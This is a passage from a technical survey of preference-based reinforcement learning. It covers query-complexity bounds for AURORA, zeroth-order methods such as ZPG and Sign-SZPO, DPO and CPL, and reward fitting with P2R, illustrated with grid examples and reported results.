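The two draws are independent, so an action can be compared with itself. With two actions on the list and uniform draws, this happens half the time, and the answers carry no information. An implementation could skip these comparisons. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026), the learner chooses both actions together and adds a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between them. The bonus is zero when the actions are identical.

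### Several decisions in a row

AURORAE runs H copies of AURORA, one for each step. At each step, the corresponding copy determines whether to request a preference comparison. The learner then takes one of the two proposed actions at random.

In AURORAE, the expert compares two actions by the return each would lead to if the expert took over afterwards. Because the expert's policy doesn't change as the learner improves, AURORAE can work forwards from the starting state, unlike PPS. Asking the expert takes no extra steps in the environment, and the learner needs no simulator. But the expert has to predict how each action would turn out, and the guarantee is relative to the expert's policy, which the learner can sometimes beat, rather than to the best policy.

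The H copies also share no information, so an answer at the second step doesn't help at the third, even if the same features matter at both. In the grid, this limits the benefit to cells the learner can reach after the same number of moves, and at most three of those have a real choice.

### What the query bound depends on

Sekhari and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, AURORAE asks at most on the order of

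H · min{T, A³β³d²/Δ²}

questions, leaving out logarithms. T is now the number of runs. The learner asks at most one question per step, so it can never ask more than HT. Δ is the smallest action gap in any state, measured under the expert's later play.

The remaining quantity, d, is the eluder dimension, which measures how much the answers to some questions reveal about others. It is the length of the longest list of questions on which each new answer could still be a surprise. A question can surprise if two candidate functions nearly agree on all the earlier questions on the list but differ by more than Δ on this one. (Nearly agreeing means that their squared differences add up to at most Δ².)

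In a one-step problem with S states and two actions, a learner that stores a separate preference for each state, as in a lookup table, has d = S, because comparisons in one state don't help it predict the preference in another. If the preference is a weighted sum of k known features, as with climbing and mud, d is of order k, up to a logarithmic factor, however many states there are.

The bound comes from counting how often the surviving functions can disagree:

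- If two actions remain on the list, some surviving function ranks another action at least as high as the truly best one. The correct function puts that action at least Δ behind, so the two functions differ by at least Δ.
- The squared differences between any two surviving functions add up to at most 4β over all past questions. Each kind of surprise can therefore recur only about 4β/Δ² times, and d limits the number of kinds.
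- A uniform draw picks the pair in dispute with probability at least 1/A². Allowing for this gives order A²βd/Δ² questions.

The published bound is larger because it also covers the phase in which AURORA favours actions that look good. For that phase, the proof crudely counts every round as a question, which introduces the d² and most of the other extra factors. By the same proof, a learner that always drew uniformly would have the smaller bound, but it would lose the protection against large losses along the way. Sekhari and colleagues conjecture that the dependence on d can be improved.

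The allowance β also varies, growing with the regression method's total error, which is of order k log T for k features and S log T for the lookup table. The accompanying table shows the effect for one step and two actions, leaving out Δ and logarithms.

| | Lookup table with S states | k shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Eluder dimension d | S | k |
| Allowance β | S | k |
| Published bound (β³d²) | S⁵ | k⁵ |
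| Uniform draws throughout (βd) | S² | k² |

With a separate duel for each state, the number of comparisons needed grows only linearly with S, up to a logarithmic factor. AURORA's guarantee is therefore worse than that of separate duels when the states have nothing in common.

The eluder dimension may also overstate the difficulty. AURORA's guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses each state. *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the eluder dimension was designed for that case and can be pessimistic when states arrive at random. Sekhari and colleagues suggest using the disagreement coefficient instead when states are random, since it is usually smaller.

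The constants are large too. With the linear link function, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, β is at least 2,890. A single question adds at most 4 to any candidate's total, so AURORA needs more than 720 questions before it can rule out even the worst candidate. In the earlier grid calculation, 495 comparisons were enough to settle all 9 cells with an oracle that is right 75% of the time. A practical version of AURORA would need a much smaller β, and the proof would no longer apply to it.

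No ε appears in the bound because the learner keeps asking until it knows the best action. The number of questions needed for a near-optimal policy follows from a separate bound on the total loss, of order √(ATβ) for each step, which holds however small the gaps are. With a lookup table, two actions and S states spread evenly over H steps, β is of order S/H, so the average loss per run falls to ε after order HSA/ε² runs. At one question per step, that is order H²SA/ε² questions, the same order as for PPS, although AURORAE's loss is relative to the expert's policy.

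### Smaller gaps and more states

For the 4 by 4 grid, the learner has a choice at 5 steps, with 2 actions and at most 3 states per step. Suppose the smallest gap is 0.4. Without β and the logarithms, the second term of the bound is

5 · 2³ · 3² / 0.4² = 2,250

If the smallest gap is 0.2, the result is 9,000, four times as large. These figures are useful only for comparison, not for predicting how many questions the learner would ask. The bound quadruples even if only one cell has the smaller gap, because Δ is the minimum over all states. Once the second term exceeds T, smaller gaps no longer raise the bound, since the learner can't ask more than once per step.

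Suppose that the learner faces one of 1,000 different maps in each run, all 4 by 4. Together, the maps have 9,000 cells with a real choice. If every answer is right 75% of the time, separate duels with a fixed number of repetitions take 110 comparisons per cell, or 990,000 in total, for 99% confidence that the results are right in every cell. But if climbing and mud explain the expert's preferences on every map, each step has only two unknown weights. With A, H and Δ fixed, AURORAE's bound is then the same for 1,000 maps as for a million.

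This saving depends on having the right features. If the expert also cares about traffic, which the learner doesn't measure, the candidate set no longer contains the correct function and the guarantee fails. The learner may measure little climbing and little mud below a cell, conclude that down is the only possible choice and never ask about the busy road there. Running a separate duel in every cell would have revealed the road. An expert's settled misconception can cause a similar problem, because wrong answers about a few cells would shift the weights the learner uses everywhere.

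### How many questions any learner needs

Sekhari and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order A/Δ² on the number of questions, using a task with one state. The bound requires a condition on the learner, because a learner that always takes the first action and never asks a question performs perfectly whenever that action is best.

One version of the result covers any learner whose expected total loss is at most of order √(AT) on every task. Each such learner has some task with gap Δ = √(A/T) on which it needs order A/Δ² = T questions, so it has to ask in a fixed share of rounds. With 2 actions and 20,000 rounds, this gap is 0.01.

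Another version holds for any gap once T is large enough, provided the learner's total loss on every task grows more slowly than any positive power of T. AURORA meets this condition on the loss.

The proof turns a learner that uses comparisons into one that uses rewards. Suppose each action gives a reward of 0 or 1. To compare two actions, the learner tries each once, declares the one with the higher reward the winner, and flips a coin if they tie. If a method could find the best action with too few comparisons, the converted learner could find it with fewer rewards than the known minimum.

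The limit and the upper bound depend on Δ in the same way, but the limit contains no β or d and grows with A instead of A³. For a single state, the duels described earlier use close to order A/Δ² comparisons, so the extra factors of A in AURORA's bound are unnecessary there.

### States with almost no gap

A single near-tie can make Δ so small that the bound says nothing useful. Sekhari and colleagues therefore prove a second bound for the same algorithm that needs no minimum gap. Choose any threshold ε, and let T_ε be the number of rounds in which the current state has a gap of at most ε. For AURORA, the number of questions is at most of order

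T_ε² β/A + A³β³d²/ε²

or T if that is smaller. The bound holds for the best choice of ε, which the learner doesn't need to know. Raising ε shrinks the second term but counts more states as near-ties.

The first term grows with the square of T_ε, so the bound is informative only if near-ties are very rare. With 2 actions, a million rounds and β as low as 1, the term exceeds T once the learner has met near-ties in about 1,400 rounds, or one in 700. With β near 3,000, about 26 such rounds are enough.

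Much of this again comes from the phase in which AURORA favours promising actions. If the learner always drew actions uniformly, the proof would give a bound of T_ε questions in near-tied states, plus order A²βd/ε² in all others. If 1% of a million rounds involved near-ties, those rounds would add at most 10,000 questions.

Most of those questions would be of little use, because choosing the wrong action in a near-tie loses little. AURORA could avoid them by accepting any action within a set tolerance, as PPS does. Near-ties can take many questions to resolve. In simulations with a fitted reward in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), reaching a 10% error rate took 413 questions on the full test set but only about 50 on a set without the closest pairs.

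### Tests and later bounds

The 2023 paper by Sekhari and colleagues contains no experiments and lists practical implementations as future work. AURORA still appears to have no published implementation. It is difficult to implement because it must keep track of every function that fits the answers, which is manageable for a short list of candidates or a few features, but not for a neural network. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls designing workable algorithms for choosing preference questions an open challenge, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues still leave efficient computation for general sets of functions to future work.

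Most later work on selective questions fits a reward function. The sharpest result for shared features is in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024), whose algorithm, APPO, needs order k²/Δ² questions for k features. APPO asks about a pair only when its uncertainty about that pair exceeds a threshold τ, which takes order k/τ² questions. Setting τ to order Δ/√k gives k²/Δ², with no factor for the number of actions. Unlike AURORA, APPO has to know Δ in advance.

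Another weakness of AURORA's bound is that β grows as the link function gets flatter. When one option is far better, a Bradley–Terry oracle picks it almost every time, so the answers barely distinguish a large difference from a very large one. If rewards range from −5 to 5, the link function is more than 5,000 times flatter at the largest difference than at zero. Ben Yahmed and colleagues (2026) and *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) remove this factor from the main term of the loss. Both methods fit a reward, and both ask in every round, so they don't reduce the number of questions.

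Ji and colleagues also ran one of the few tests without a separate reward model. Their practical method, ADPO, trains a language model directly on comparisons of its answers, although the model's own probabilities serve as an implicit reward. It uses a human preference only when the model is unsure which of two answers is better, and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction.

| Training method | Human comparisons | Average score on six benchmarks |
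|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Comparisons as they came, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without the model's own labels | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |

ADPO did slightly better overall with about half the comparisons, but worse on three of the six benchmarks. The gain appears to come from the extra training on the model's own labels rather than from selective asking. When Ji and colleagues discarded the pairs the model was confident about, it scored slightly lower than a model trained on fewer, unselected comparisons. *AERO* (2026) similarly sends only some cases to the expert and labels the rest itself.

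In other tests with fitted rewards, results vary on how much selection helps. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, needed fewer comparisons when they chose pairs by uncertainty rather than uniformly. In *LEMUR* (2026), choosing uncertain pairs helped only modestly, and the amount of behaviour shown in each question mattered more.

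Some evidence comes from multi-step tasks in which the expert supplies actions rather than comparisons. The learner in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) asked for help near traffic cones and a roadblock but not on open road, and asked less often as it mastered each situation. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) treats each correction as a preference for the expert's action over the learner's, and applies that preference to the states it predicts the learner would have reached next. This reduced the number of demonstrations needed in simulation without a hand-designed reward, but it assumes that the expert's correction is always optimal.

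## Comparing whole trajectories and adjusting the policy directly

PPS, BSAD and AURORA all settle one decision at a time, so they are hard to use with an expert who can judge only complete runs. The learner could instead treat every route as a separate option and compare the routes with each other, but the number of routes grows too quickly for this to work on larger grids. The 4 by 4 grid has about twice as many routes as cells with a real choice, while a 10 by 10 grid has 600 times as many.

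| Grid | Cells with a choice | Routes | Comparisons with a duel in each cell | Comparisons with one duel among all routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 9 | 20 | 126 | 117 |
| 6 by 6 | 25 | 252 | 400 | 1,477 |
| 10 by 10 | 81 | 48,620 | 1,458 | 284,908 |

The last two columns assume an oracle that is right 75% of the time on every pair, and 99% confidence in the result. The figures for duels in each cell are upper limits on the average number of comparisons with early stopping. The figures for routes are the lower limit Zhu and colleagues proved for options with nothing in common. In the smallest grid the two approaches need about the same number of comparisons, but in the largest the search among routes needs nearly 200 times as many as the duels.

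A search that treats routes as separate ignores how much they overlap. Two routes can share four of their six moves, yet comparing them doesn't narrow down the other 18. Methods that adjust the policy directly avoid this by describing the policy with d numbers, called parameters. In the grid, each choice cell could have one parameter θ, and the learner would move down from that cell with probability 1 / (1 + e^−θ). All 20 routes then depend on the same 9 parameters, so one comparison can change the probability of every route.

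### Early searches among policies

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked an expert to compare short runs of two policies that began in the same state. Their method assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind, and it infers that policy, rather than a reward function, from the answers. It learned effectively on four benchmark problems, and they found that choosing the questions actively could be substantially more efficient than choosing them at random.

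*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning: Evolutionary Direct Policy Search using a Preference-based Racing Algorithm* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that compares policies directly, without estimating reward or utility. The method keeps a set of candidate policies and compares sample runs in pairs until it can pick the best candidates with high probability. An evolutionary search then uses this ranking to produce new candidates. Because preferences can form a cycle, the guarantee concerns the Smith set, the smallest group of policies whose members all beat every policy outside it. In the earlier cycle of policies X, Y and Z, all three belong to the Smith set.

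*Programming by Feedback*, also from 2014, continues work that began in 2011 with *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, in which an expert ranks a robot's demonstrations. The learner in the 2011 paper estimates each policy's return from the expert's rankings and uses that estimate to build the next candidate. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) places the 2014 method in the same category, with methods that estimate a reward or utility before searching for a policy.

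### Estimating a slope from comparisons

When a new candidate loses, a simple evolutionary search keeps the old policy and tries again. A perturbation method also uses the loss, by moving the parameters in the opposite direction. Zhang and Ying's first method of this kind, ZPG, repeats five operations:

1. It draws a random direction v and moves all d parameters a small distance μ in that direction.
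2. It runs the old policy and the new one N times each, which gives N pairs of runs.
3. It shows each pair to M judges and records the share who prefer the new policy's run.
4. It converts each share into a difference in return by applying the link function in reverse, and averages the N differences.
5. It multiplies the average by d/μ and by a step size, and moves the parameters that far along v. A negative average moves them the other way.

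The fourth operation requires a known link function. If 88% of judges prefer the new run, the Bradley–Terry model implies a difference in return of 2, while a linear link implies 0.76. A learner with the wrong link would still move in the right direction, but by the wrong amount.

Zhang and Ying measure progress by the gradient, the list of slopes that shows how quickly the expected return rises with each parameter. To bring the squared length of the gradient down to ε, ZPG needs at most on the order of

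d⁸H³ / ε⁵

answers, leaving out a logarithm. For the 4 by 4 grid with d = 9, H = 6 and ε = 0.1, this expression comes to about 10¹⁵, compared with 495 for separate duels with a 75% oracle. It is only an upper bound, and the two methods don't promise the same thing, but it offers no assurance that ZPG would be economical.

Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a 5 by 5 grid where each move went in the opposite direction 40% of the time. The policy had 100 parameters. ZPG took 1,000 steps, with 1,000 pairs of runs per step and 1,000 simulated judges per pair, for a total of a billion answers. It ended with an average return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a learner that fitted a reward model. In another test with a different link function, using 100 judges per pair instead of 1,000 lowered ZPG's return from 2.13 to 2.02, a difference within the margins of error. The main test therefore probably used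 more answers than it needed, but even 100 judges per pair gave 100 million answers for such a small task. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that needing so many answers may make the method less practical, and suggest reusing answers from earlier steps or replacing people with an AI judge.

### Using only the sign

In 2026, Zhang and Ying, in *Sign-SZPO*, removed the need to know the link function. The new method discards the size of the estimated difference and keeps only its sign:

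1. It draws a random direction v from a normal distribution and creates a new policy with parameters θ + μv.
2. It makes D runs with each policy and asks the oracle which batch is better. It does this N times, with fresh runs each time.
3. It takes a majority vote over the N answers.
4. It adds αv to the parameters if the new policy won the vote and subtracts αv if it lost, where α is the step size.

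For a small change, the difference in expected return is about μ times the inner product of v and the gradient, so the vote indicates whether moving along v increases expected return. Suppose a policy has two parameters, with slopes of 0.3 and −0.1. If v is (0.5, 1.2), the inner product is 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.03, so the new policy is slightly better and should win the vote. The learner then raises both parameters, although it should have lowered the second, whose slope is negative.

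Such mistakes cancel out over many random directions. If every vote is right, the average step points along the gradient and has length √(2/π) · α, or about 0.8α. But a single step has length about α√d, where d is the number of parameters, and most of it is perpendicular to the gradient. The average progress uphill is therefore 0.8α from a step of about 3α with 9 parameters, and from a step of about 77α with 6,000, which is why the number of parameters matters so much in the bounds.

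### What the convergence rate means

Zhang and Ying prove that the expected length of the gradient is at most of order

√(Hd/T) + μd + (1/μ) · (1/(σ′(0)√N) + ε_D)

leaving out logarithms. The result applies to a policy picked at random from the T policies that the learner passes through. The terms have different causes:

- √(Hd/T) is what remains to be climbed after T steps. More steps reduce it.
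- μd is the error from treating the return as a straight slope over the distance μ.
- 1/(σ′(0)√N) is the risk that the majority is wrong. It shrinks with more votes and with a more discerning oracle. σ′(0) is the steepness of the link function where two options are equal, which is 1/4 for Bradley–Terry.
- ε_D is the difference in expected return below which comparisons of batches of D runs may favour the worse policy because of luck. It is at most of order H/√D.

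The last two errors are divided by μ, so the learner can't make its perturbations arbitrarily small. A tiny perturbation makes the two policies so similar that the oracle can't reliably tell them apart. The best μ depends on the link function and ε_D, which are both unknown to the learner, so in practice the user has to tune it.

With the best μ, the bound becomes

√d · (√(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D)

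The number of comparisons is T · N. If we treat σ′(0) as a constant, making each term at most ε takes T of order Hd/ε² and N of order d²/ε⁴, for a total of order Hd³/ε⁶ comparisons. The table compares this total with ZPG's for the same target, a gradient of length at most ε.

| | ZPG | Sign-SZPO |
|---|---|---|
| Link function | Known | Unknown |
| Steps (T) | Hd/ε² | Hd/ε² |
| Answers | H³d⁸/ε¹⁰ | Hd³/ε⁶ |
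| Runs | H³d⁴/ε⁶ | H³d⁵/ε¹⁰ |

By these bounds, Sign-SZPO needs far fewer answers but more runs, because each answer compares two batches of runs. Each batch must contain on the order of H²d²/ε⁴ runs. For the 4 by 4 grid with ε = 0.1, that is 29 million runs per batch, too many for a person to judge. Batches are unnecessary if the link function is linear over the whole range of returns.

Chen and colleagues show that when the link function is unknown, comparisons can determine the gradient only up to an unknown positive multiple. For example, if every return doubles and the link function becomes half as steep, the probability of every answer stays the same. For general optimisation from comparisons, their method finds a nearly stationary point, measured by this multiple of the gradient, with order d²/ε⁶ comparisons. This is lower than the count for Sign-SZPO by a factor of d, but their oracle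 compares both options on the same random sample, which removes much of the noise. A learner in a sequential task usually can't make the same random events occur in two runs.

Even the direction of improvement can be impossible to recover if the oracle makes too few errors. Chen and colleagues construct two problems that amount to two possible changes to a policy. The first change gains 3 points in half of all cases and loses 1 in the rest, while the second gains 1 point in half of all cases and loses 3 in the rest. An error-free oracle that ranks single outcomes prefers each change exactly half the time, even though the first improves the policy on average and the second makes it worse.

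The *Sign-SZPO* paper has a similar example in which small improvements lose most comparisons. The old policy always earns 1 point. The new one takes an action worth 2 points with probability x, and otherwise takes one with a 20% chance of earning 5 points and an 80% chance of earning none. Its average return is 1 + x, so it is better for any positive x. But an error-free oracle that sees one run of each policy prefers the new one with probability 0.2 + 0.8x, which exceeds one half only if x is above 0.375. With a Bradley–Terry oracle, the threshold is about 0.277.

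### A stationary policy may be far from optimal

Both methods guarantee only a nearly stationary policy, one where the slopes are close to zero. Cells (2,3) and (3,3) of the grid show how little this can mean. With the points used earlier, moving right in (2,3) earns 4. Moving down earns 6 if the learner then moves down in (3,3), and 2 if it then moves right. Let p and q be the probabilities of moving down in (2,3) and (3,3). The expected return from (2,3) is

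4 + p(4q − 2)

If p and q are both 0.001, the learner collects about 4 points instead of 6. But the slopes for the two parameters are about −0.002 and 0.000004, so the policy easily qualifies as nearly stationary. The first slope also has the wrong sign, because moving down looks bad while the learner still chooses badly in (3,3). PPS avoids this problem by learning what to do in (3,3) first.

Zhang and Ying note that stronger conditions on the shape of the return would guarantee the best policy, but that these conditions rarely hold for neural networks. They conjecture that such a guarantee could also be proved for Sign-SZPO when the policy is a table. Neither ZPG nor Sign-SZPO explores strategically, so a good route that the current policy almost never takes may not appear in any comparison.

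### Tests on simulated robots

Zhang and Ying tested Sign-SZPO on HalfCheetah, a running robot with two legs, and Hopper, which has one. Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the policy was a neural network with about 6,000 parameters. The simulated oracles followed either a Bradley–Terry or a linear link function, but the methods that needed a link function always assumed Bradley–Terry. The table shows the average return of the final policy over 50 repetitions.

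| Method | HalfCheetah, Bradley–Terry | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, Bradley–Terry | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolutionary search | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

With the wrong link function, ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each. Under the linear link, Sign-SZPO clearly outperformed ZPG on HalfCheetah, but their confidence intervals overlap slightly on Hopper. ZPG still did well because an incorrect link function distorts the size of each step but not its direction.

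Each method took 1,000 steps. The perturbation methods made one pair of runs per step, or 2,000 runs in total, but 101 simulated oracles judged every pair, giving 101,000 answers. On Hopper, a single Bradley–Terry oracle would pick the better of two runs that differed by 100 points only 52% of the time, while a majority of 101 would pick it about 69% of the time. Zhang and Ying point out that, for Sign-SZPO, a panel is equivalent to a single, more discerning oracle. A user with one weak oracle would still have to collect the extra answers.

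Every method also started from a policy trained to imitate 30 runs by an expert. Sign-SZPO made its updates with AdamW, a standard optimiser that combines information from past steps, which the proof doesn't cover. With H = 1,000 and d = 6,000, the bound requires millions of steps, so the theory can't explain the results achieved in 1,000. Zhang and Ying suggest that practical problems are much easier than the worst case, and that these robots involve little randomness, so single runs were enough.

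In a smaller test on CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a cart, Sign-SZPO improved faster as the number of pairs per step rose from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. In another, on a 5 by 5 grid with random disturbances, it nearly matched the best other methods when those methods had the correct link function and did better than most of them when they didn't. The grid test used 1,000 runs per step and 100 oracles, so it isn't evidence that a noisy task needs few answers.

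### Replacing the reward with the policy

Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in 2023 for fine-tuning language models. DPO uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula for rewards but rewrites the reward in terms of the policy, so the learner can fit the policy to the preferences in a single stage.

The derivation starts with a one-step task. Suppose the learner wants a high reward r but also wants to stay close to a reference policy π_ref, such as an existing language model. It maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_ref. The best policy then has a simple form, which Zhang and Ying give as

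π⋆(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x) · e^(r(x, a)/β)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, a) = β ln(π⋆(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) + c(x)

The term c(x) depends on the situation x but not on the action. It therefore cancels when the expert compares two actions in the same situation, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = β ln(π⋆(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) − β ln(π⋆(b|x) / π_ref(b|x))

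Only policies remain in this formula. The learner substitutes its own policy for π⋆ and adjusts that policy until the observed answers are as likely as possible.

In the grid cell where down is worth 6 and right is worth 4, a Bradley–Terry oracle prefers down 88% of the time. With β = 1 and a reference policy that moves each way half the time, DPO learns to move down with probability 0.88, the same rate at which the oracle prefers it. This policy loses an average of 0.24 points compared with always moving down. With β = 0.1, the learned policy moves down almost every time. A smaller β brings the target closer to the best policy, but it also weakens the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

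For a task with several steps, the same algebra gives

r(s, a) = β ln(π⋆(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) + V(s) − E[V(s′)]

where V is the best achievable value, including the penalty for leaving the reference policy, and s′ is the next state. If nothing is random, the V terms cancel from one step to the next along a run, leaving only V of the starting state. Two complete runs from the same start share that value, so it cancels too. If transitions are random, each run keeps an extra term for how lucky its transitions were, and this term doesn't cancel. This is why DPO suits text generation, where adding a word to a text has only one result, but not a robot in the wind.

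In Zhang and Ying's 5 by 5 grid with reversed moves, DPO's average return was −4.13. They attribute this to both the random transitions and the pull towards a poor reference policy. The reference policy appears to have mattered much more, because online DPO, which differed only in using the current policy as the reference, reached 1.71. On the robots, however, online DPO did much worse than the perturbation methods, scoring 537 on HalfCheetah and 1,250 on Hopper under the correct link function.

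### Contrastive Preference Learning

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL; Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) extends the substitution to tasks with random transitions by assuming that the expert compares the regret of two segments instead of their rewards. Regret doesn't depend on how lucky the transitions were, so the substitution leaves no extra term.

CPL also needs a preference for some randomness in the policy, controlled by a temperature α. Under this objective, an action's advantage, which is its regret with the sign reversed, is

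A⋆(s, a) = α ln π⋆(a|s)

(Even the best action has a slightly negative advantage here, because values now include a bonus for randomness.) Substituting this into the regret version of Bradley–Terry gives the probability that the expert prefers segment 1 to segment 2:

P = e^(L₁) / (e^(L₁) + e^(L₂)), with L = α Σ ln π⋆(aₜ|sₜ)

The original formula also discounts later steps. With α = 1 and no discounting, e^L is the product of the probabilities the policy gives to the actions in the segment. Suppose these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 in one segment and 0.4 and 0.5 in the other. The products are 0.72 and 0.20, so the predicted probability that the expert prefers the first segment is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.20), or about 78%. Training raises the probability of actions in preferred segments relative to those in rejected ones.

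Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy for this objective from unlimited answers, if the regret model is correct. They also show that DPO is the special case of CPL in which segments are one step long and start in the same state. With limited data, many policies can fit the answers equally well, including some that favour actions that no segment contains, so CPL includes an adjustment that favours actions in the data.

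The main tests of CPL used six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. The segments had 64 steps and came from policies that succeeded about half the time. A simulated expert compared the segments by their regret. With 10,000 comparisons and direct readings of the robot's state, CPL beat earlier methods on 5 of the 6 tasks. With camera images, it did about as well on most tasks as P-IQL, which fits a reward function. CPL took 10.2 hours to learn from images, and P-IQL took 16.5.

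CPL did better still when the data included every possible comparison among 2,500 segments, about 3.1 million pairs. A consistent, error-free expert would not need to judge them all, because the pairs amount to a complete ranking, which a good sorting method could produce with roughly 25,000 comparisons.

Hejna and colleagues also used 100 or 500 human preferences for each of four walking and hopping datasets. CPL was clearly best on one dataset, tied for best on another, and came second on a third. On the fourth it scored 48, compared with 77 for the best method, perhaps because the one person who labelled that dataset followed a fixed set of rules that didn't match regret. The preference counts are low partly because the researchers first trained a separate model to predict the human preferences between segments, then used it to label many more pairs. The learner also had existing recordings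 of behaviour, so these counts don't apply to a learner that starts without any.

### Whether an implicit reward counts as no reward

Hejna and colleagues prove that any policy CPL learns is optimal for some reward function, but this is true of every policy, because a reward can give 1 point for the policy's own choices and nothing for others. A better test of whether a method learns a reward is how it uses the expert's answers. DPO and CPL adjust the policy until it reproduces how often the expert prefers each option, and the logarithms of the policy's probabilities then serve as scores. The original DPO paper refers to this in its subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

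By this test, DPO and CPL remove the separate reward model but keep the assumption behind it, because they depend on the link function just as reward fitting does. Sign-SZPO also assumes that a reward exists, but it uses the answers only to decide which way to move the policy and does not fit scores to them. It is therefore better described as learning without a reward model. When counting comparisons, it makes more sense to group DPO and CPL with methods that fit a reward.

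### If people judge regret

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with two segments of a task that deducts 1 point per step. One segment moves two steps towards the goal and the other two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so an oracle that adds up rewards chooses between them at random. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so an oracle that judges regret will usually prefer the first. A comparison judged by regret therefore gives more information about the policy. In earlier experiments, Knox and colleagues needed fewer preference labels with the regret model than with partial return, for both human and simulated answers.

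Judging regret would also help methods that compare complete runs. The shortfall of a policy equals the average total regret of its runs:

V⋆(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E Σ [V⋆(sₜ) − Q⋆(sₜ, aₜ)]

Average regret therefore ranks policies in the same order as average return, but excludes the effect of chance in the transitions. In the earlier lottery, one error-free answer would be enough if the expert knew how good each action was.

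If people judge trajectories by regret but the learner assumes that they add up rewards, the "reward" it fits is an estimate of the advantage. The simplest way to use this estimate is to take the highest-scoring action in each state, with no further planning and no explicit reward. Treating the exact advantage as a reward would lead to the same choices. The best action in every state would score 0 and every other action less, so looking further ahead could not change which action is best.

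An estimate of the advantage can mislead a learner that treats it as a reward, because preferences don't determine the overall level of the scores, just as they don't for rewards. Suppose the fitted scores around a loop in the road add up to 0.1 instead of 0 or less. A learner that treats them as rewards will circle forever. If every loop has a negative total, the learner will try to end the run, even in a task where it should continue. Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grids, with 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences each. Planning with the scores as rewards and simply choosing the action with the highest score performed differently in 75 runs, and the explanation correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

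Adding segments that continue after the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, reduced the problem but did not remove it. CPL learns the policy directly, so it has no scores to add up around a loop. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) cites the doubts about partial return and the difficulty of the later planning stage as reasons for this approach.

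## How a fitted reward model changes the number of queries

A learner can use the expert's answers to estimate the hidden reward and then plan with that estimate, instead of using the answers to choose actions directly. It usually looks for the reward that makes the observed answers most probable. Planning requires computation and possibly more steps in the environment, but no more questions to the expert.

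Fitting a reward model can save many comparisons when a few features determine the reward in every state. When states have nothing in common, it can take more comparisons than separate duels, because the learner has to find out how much better one option is than another, while a duel only has to establish which is better.

### Rewards that depend on a few features

Suppose an expert choosing routes on 4 by 4 maps cares only about climbing and mud, and minds a metre of mud no more than a metre of climbing. The learner then has to estimate only one number, between 0 and 1, for how much the expert minds mud relative to climbing. It can first ask the expert to compare two routes that would be equally good if the number were 0.5. The answer rules out half the range, and each later answer halves what is left. Ten error-free answers narrow the range to about 0.001. If each answer is right 75% of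 the time, repeating every question with the early-stopping rule takes at most 140 answers on average for 99% confidence.

The same fitted number can be used to rank the routes on every map, so ranking routes on 1,000 maps takes no more comparisons than on one, except where two routes are almost tied. Running separate duels for each map would take 9,000 comparisons, even with an error-free oracle. AURORA also shares answers between states, but it learns a separate preference function for each step because it compares actions by their long-run value. A reward describes only an action's immediate effect, so the same weights can apply at every step.

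Wang and colleagues turn this idea into a general method, the Preference-to-Reward Interface (P2R). P2R supplies an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with estimated rewards. It makes one run with a random policy as a reference and keeps a set of candidate rewards. When the algorithm requests the reward for a new run, P2R does the following:

1. It checks how much better or worse than the reference each candidate rates the run.
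2. If the candidates roughly agree, it returns that difference without asking the expert.
3. If they disagree, it asks the oracle to compare the run with the reference m times and converts the share of wins into a difference in reward.
4. It discards candidates that fit the collected results poorly.

P2R needs at most on the order of d²/(α²g²) answers from the expert, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the eluder dimension of the candidate rewards, α is the smallest slope of the link function, and g is the error in the rewards that the reinforcement learning algorithm can tolerate. P2R meets only about d runs on which the candidates still disagree. It asks the expert about each one on the order of d/(α²g²) times, because the combined error on these runs must stay small enough to keep the true reward in the set. If the expert had to judge every run, the total would grow with the number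 of runs the algorithm makes, but with P2R it doesn't.

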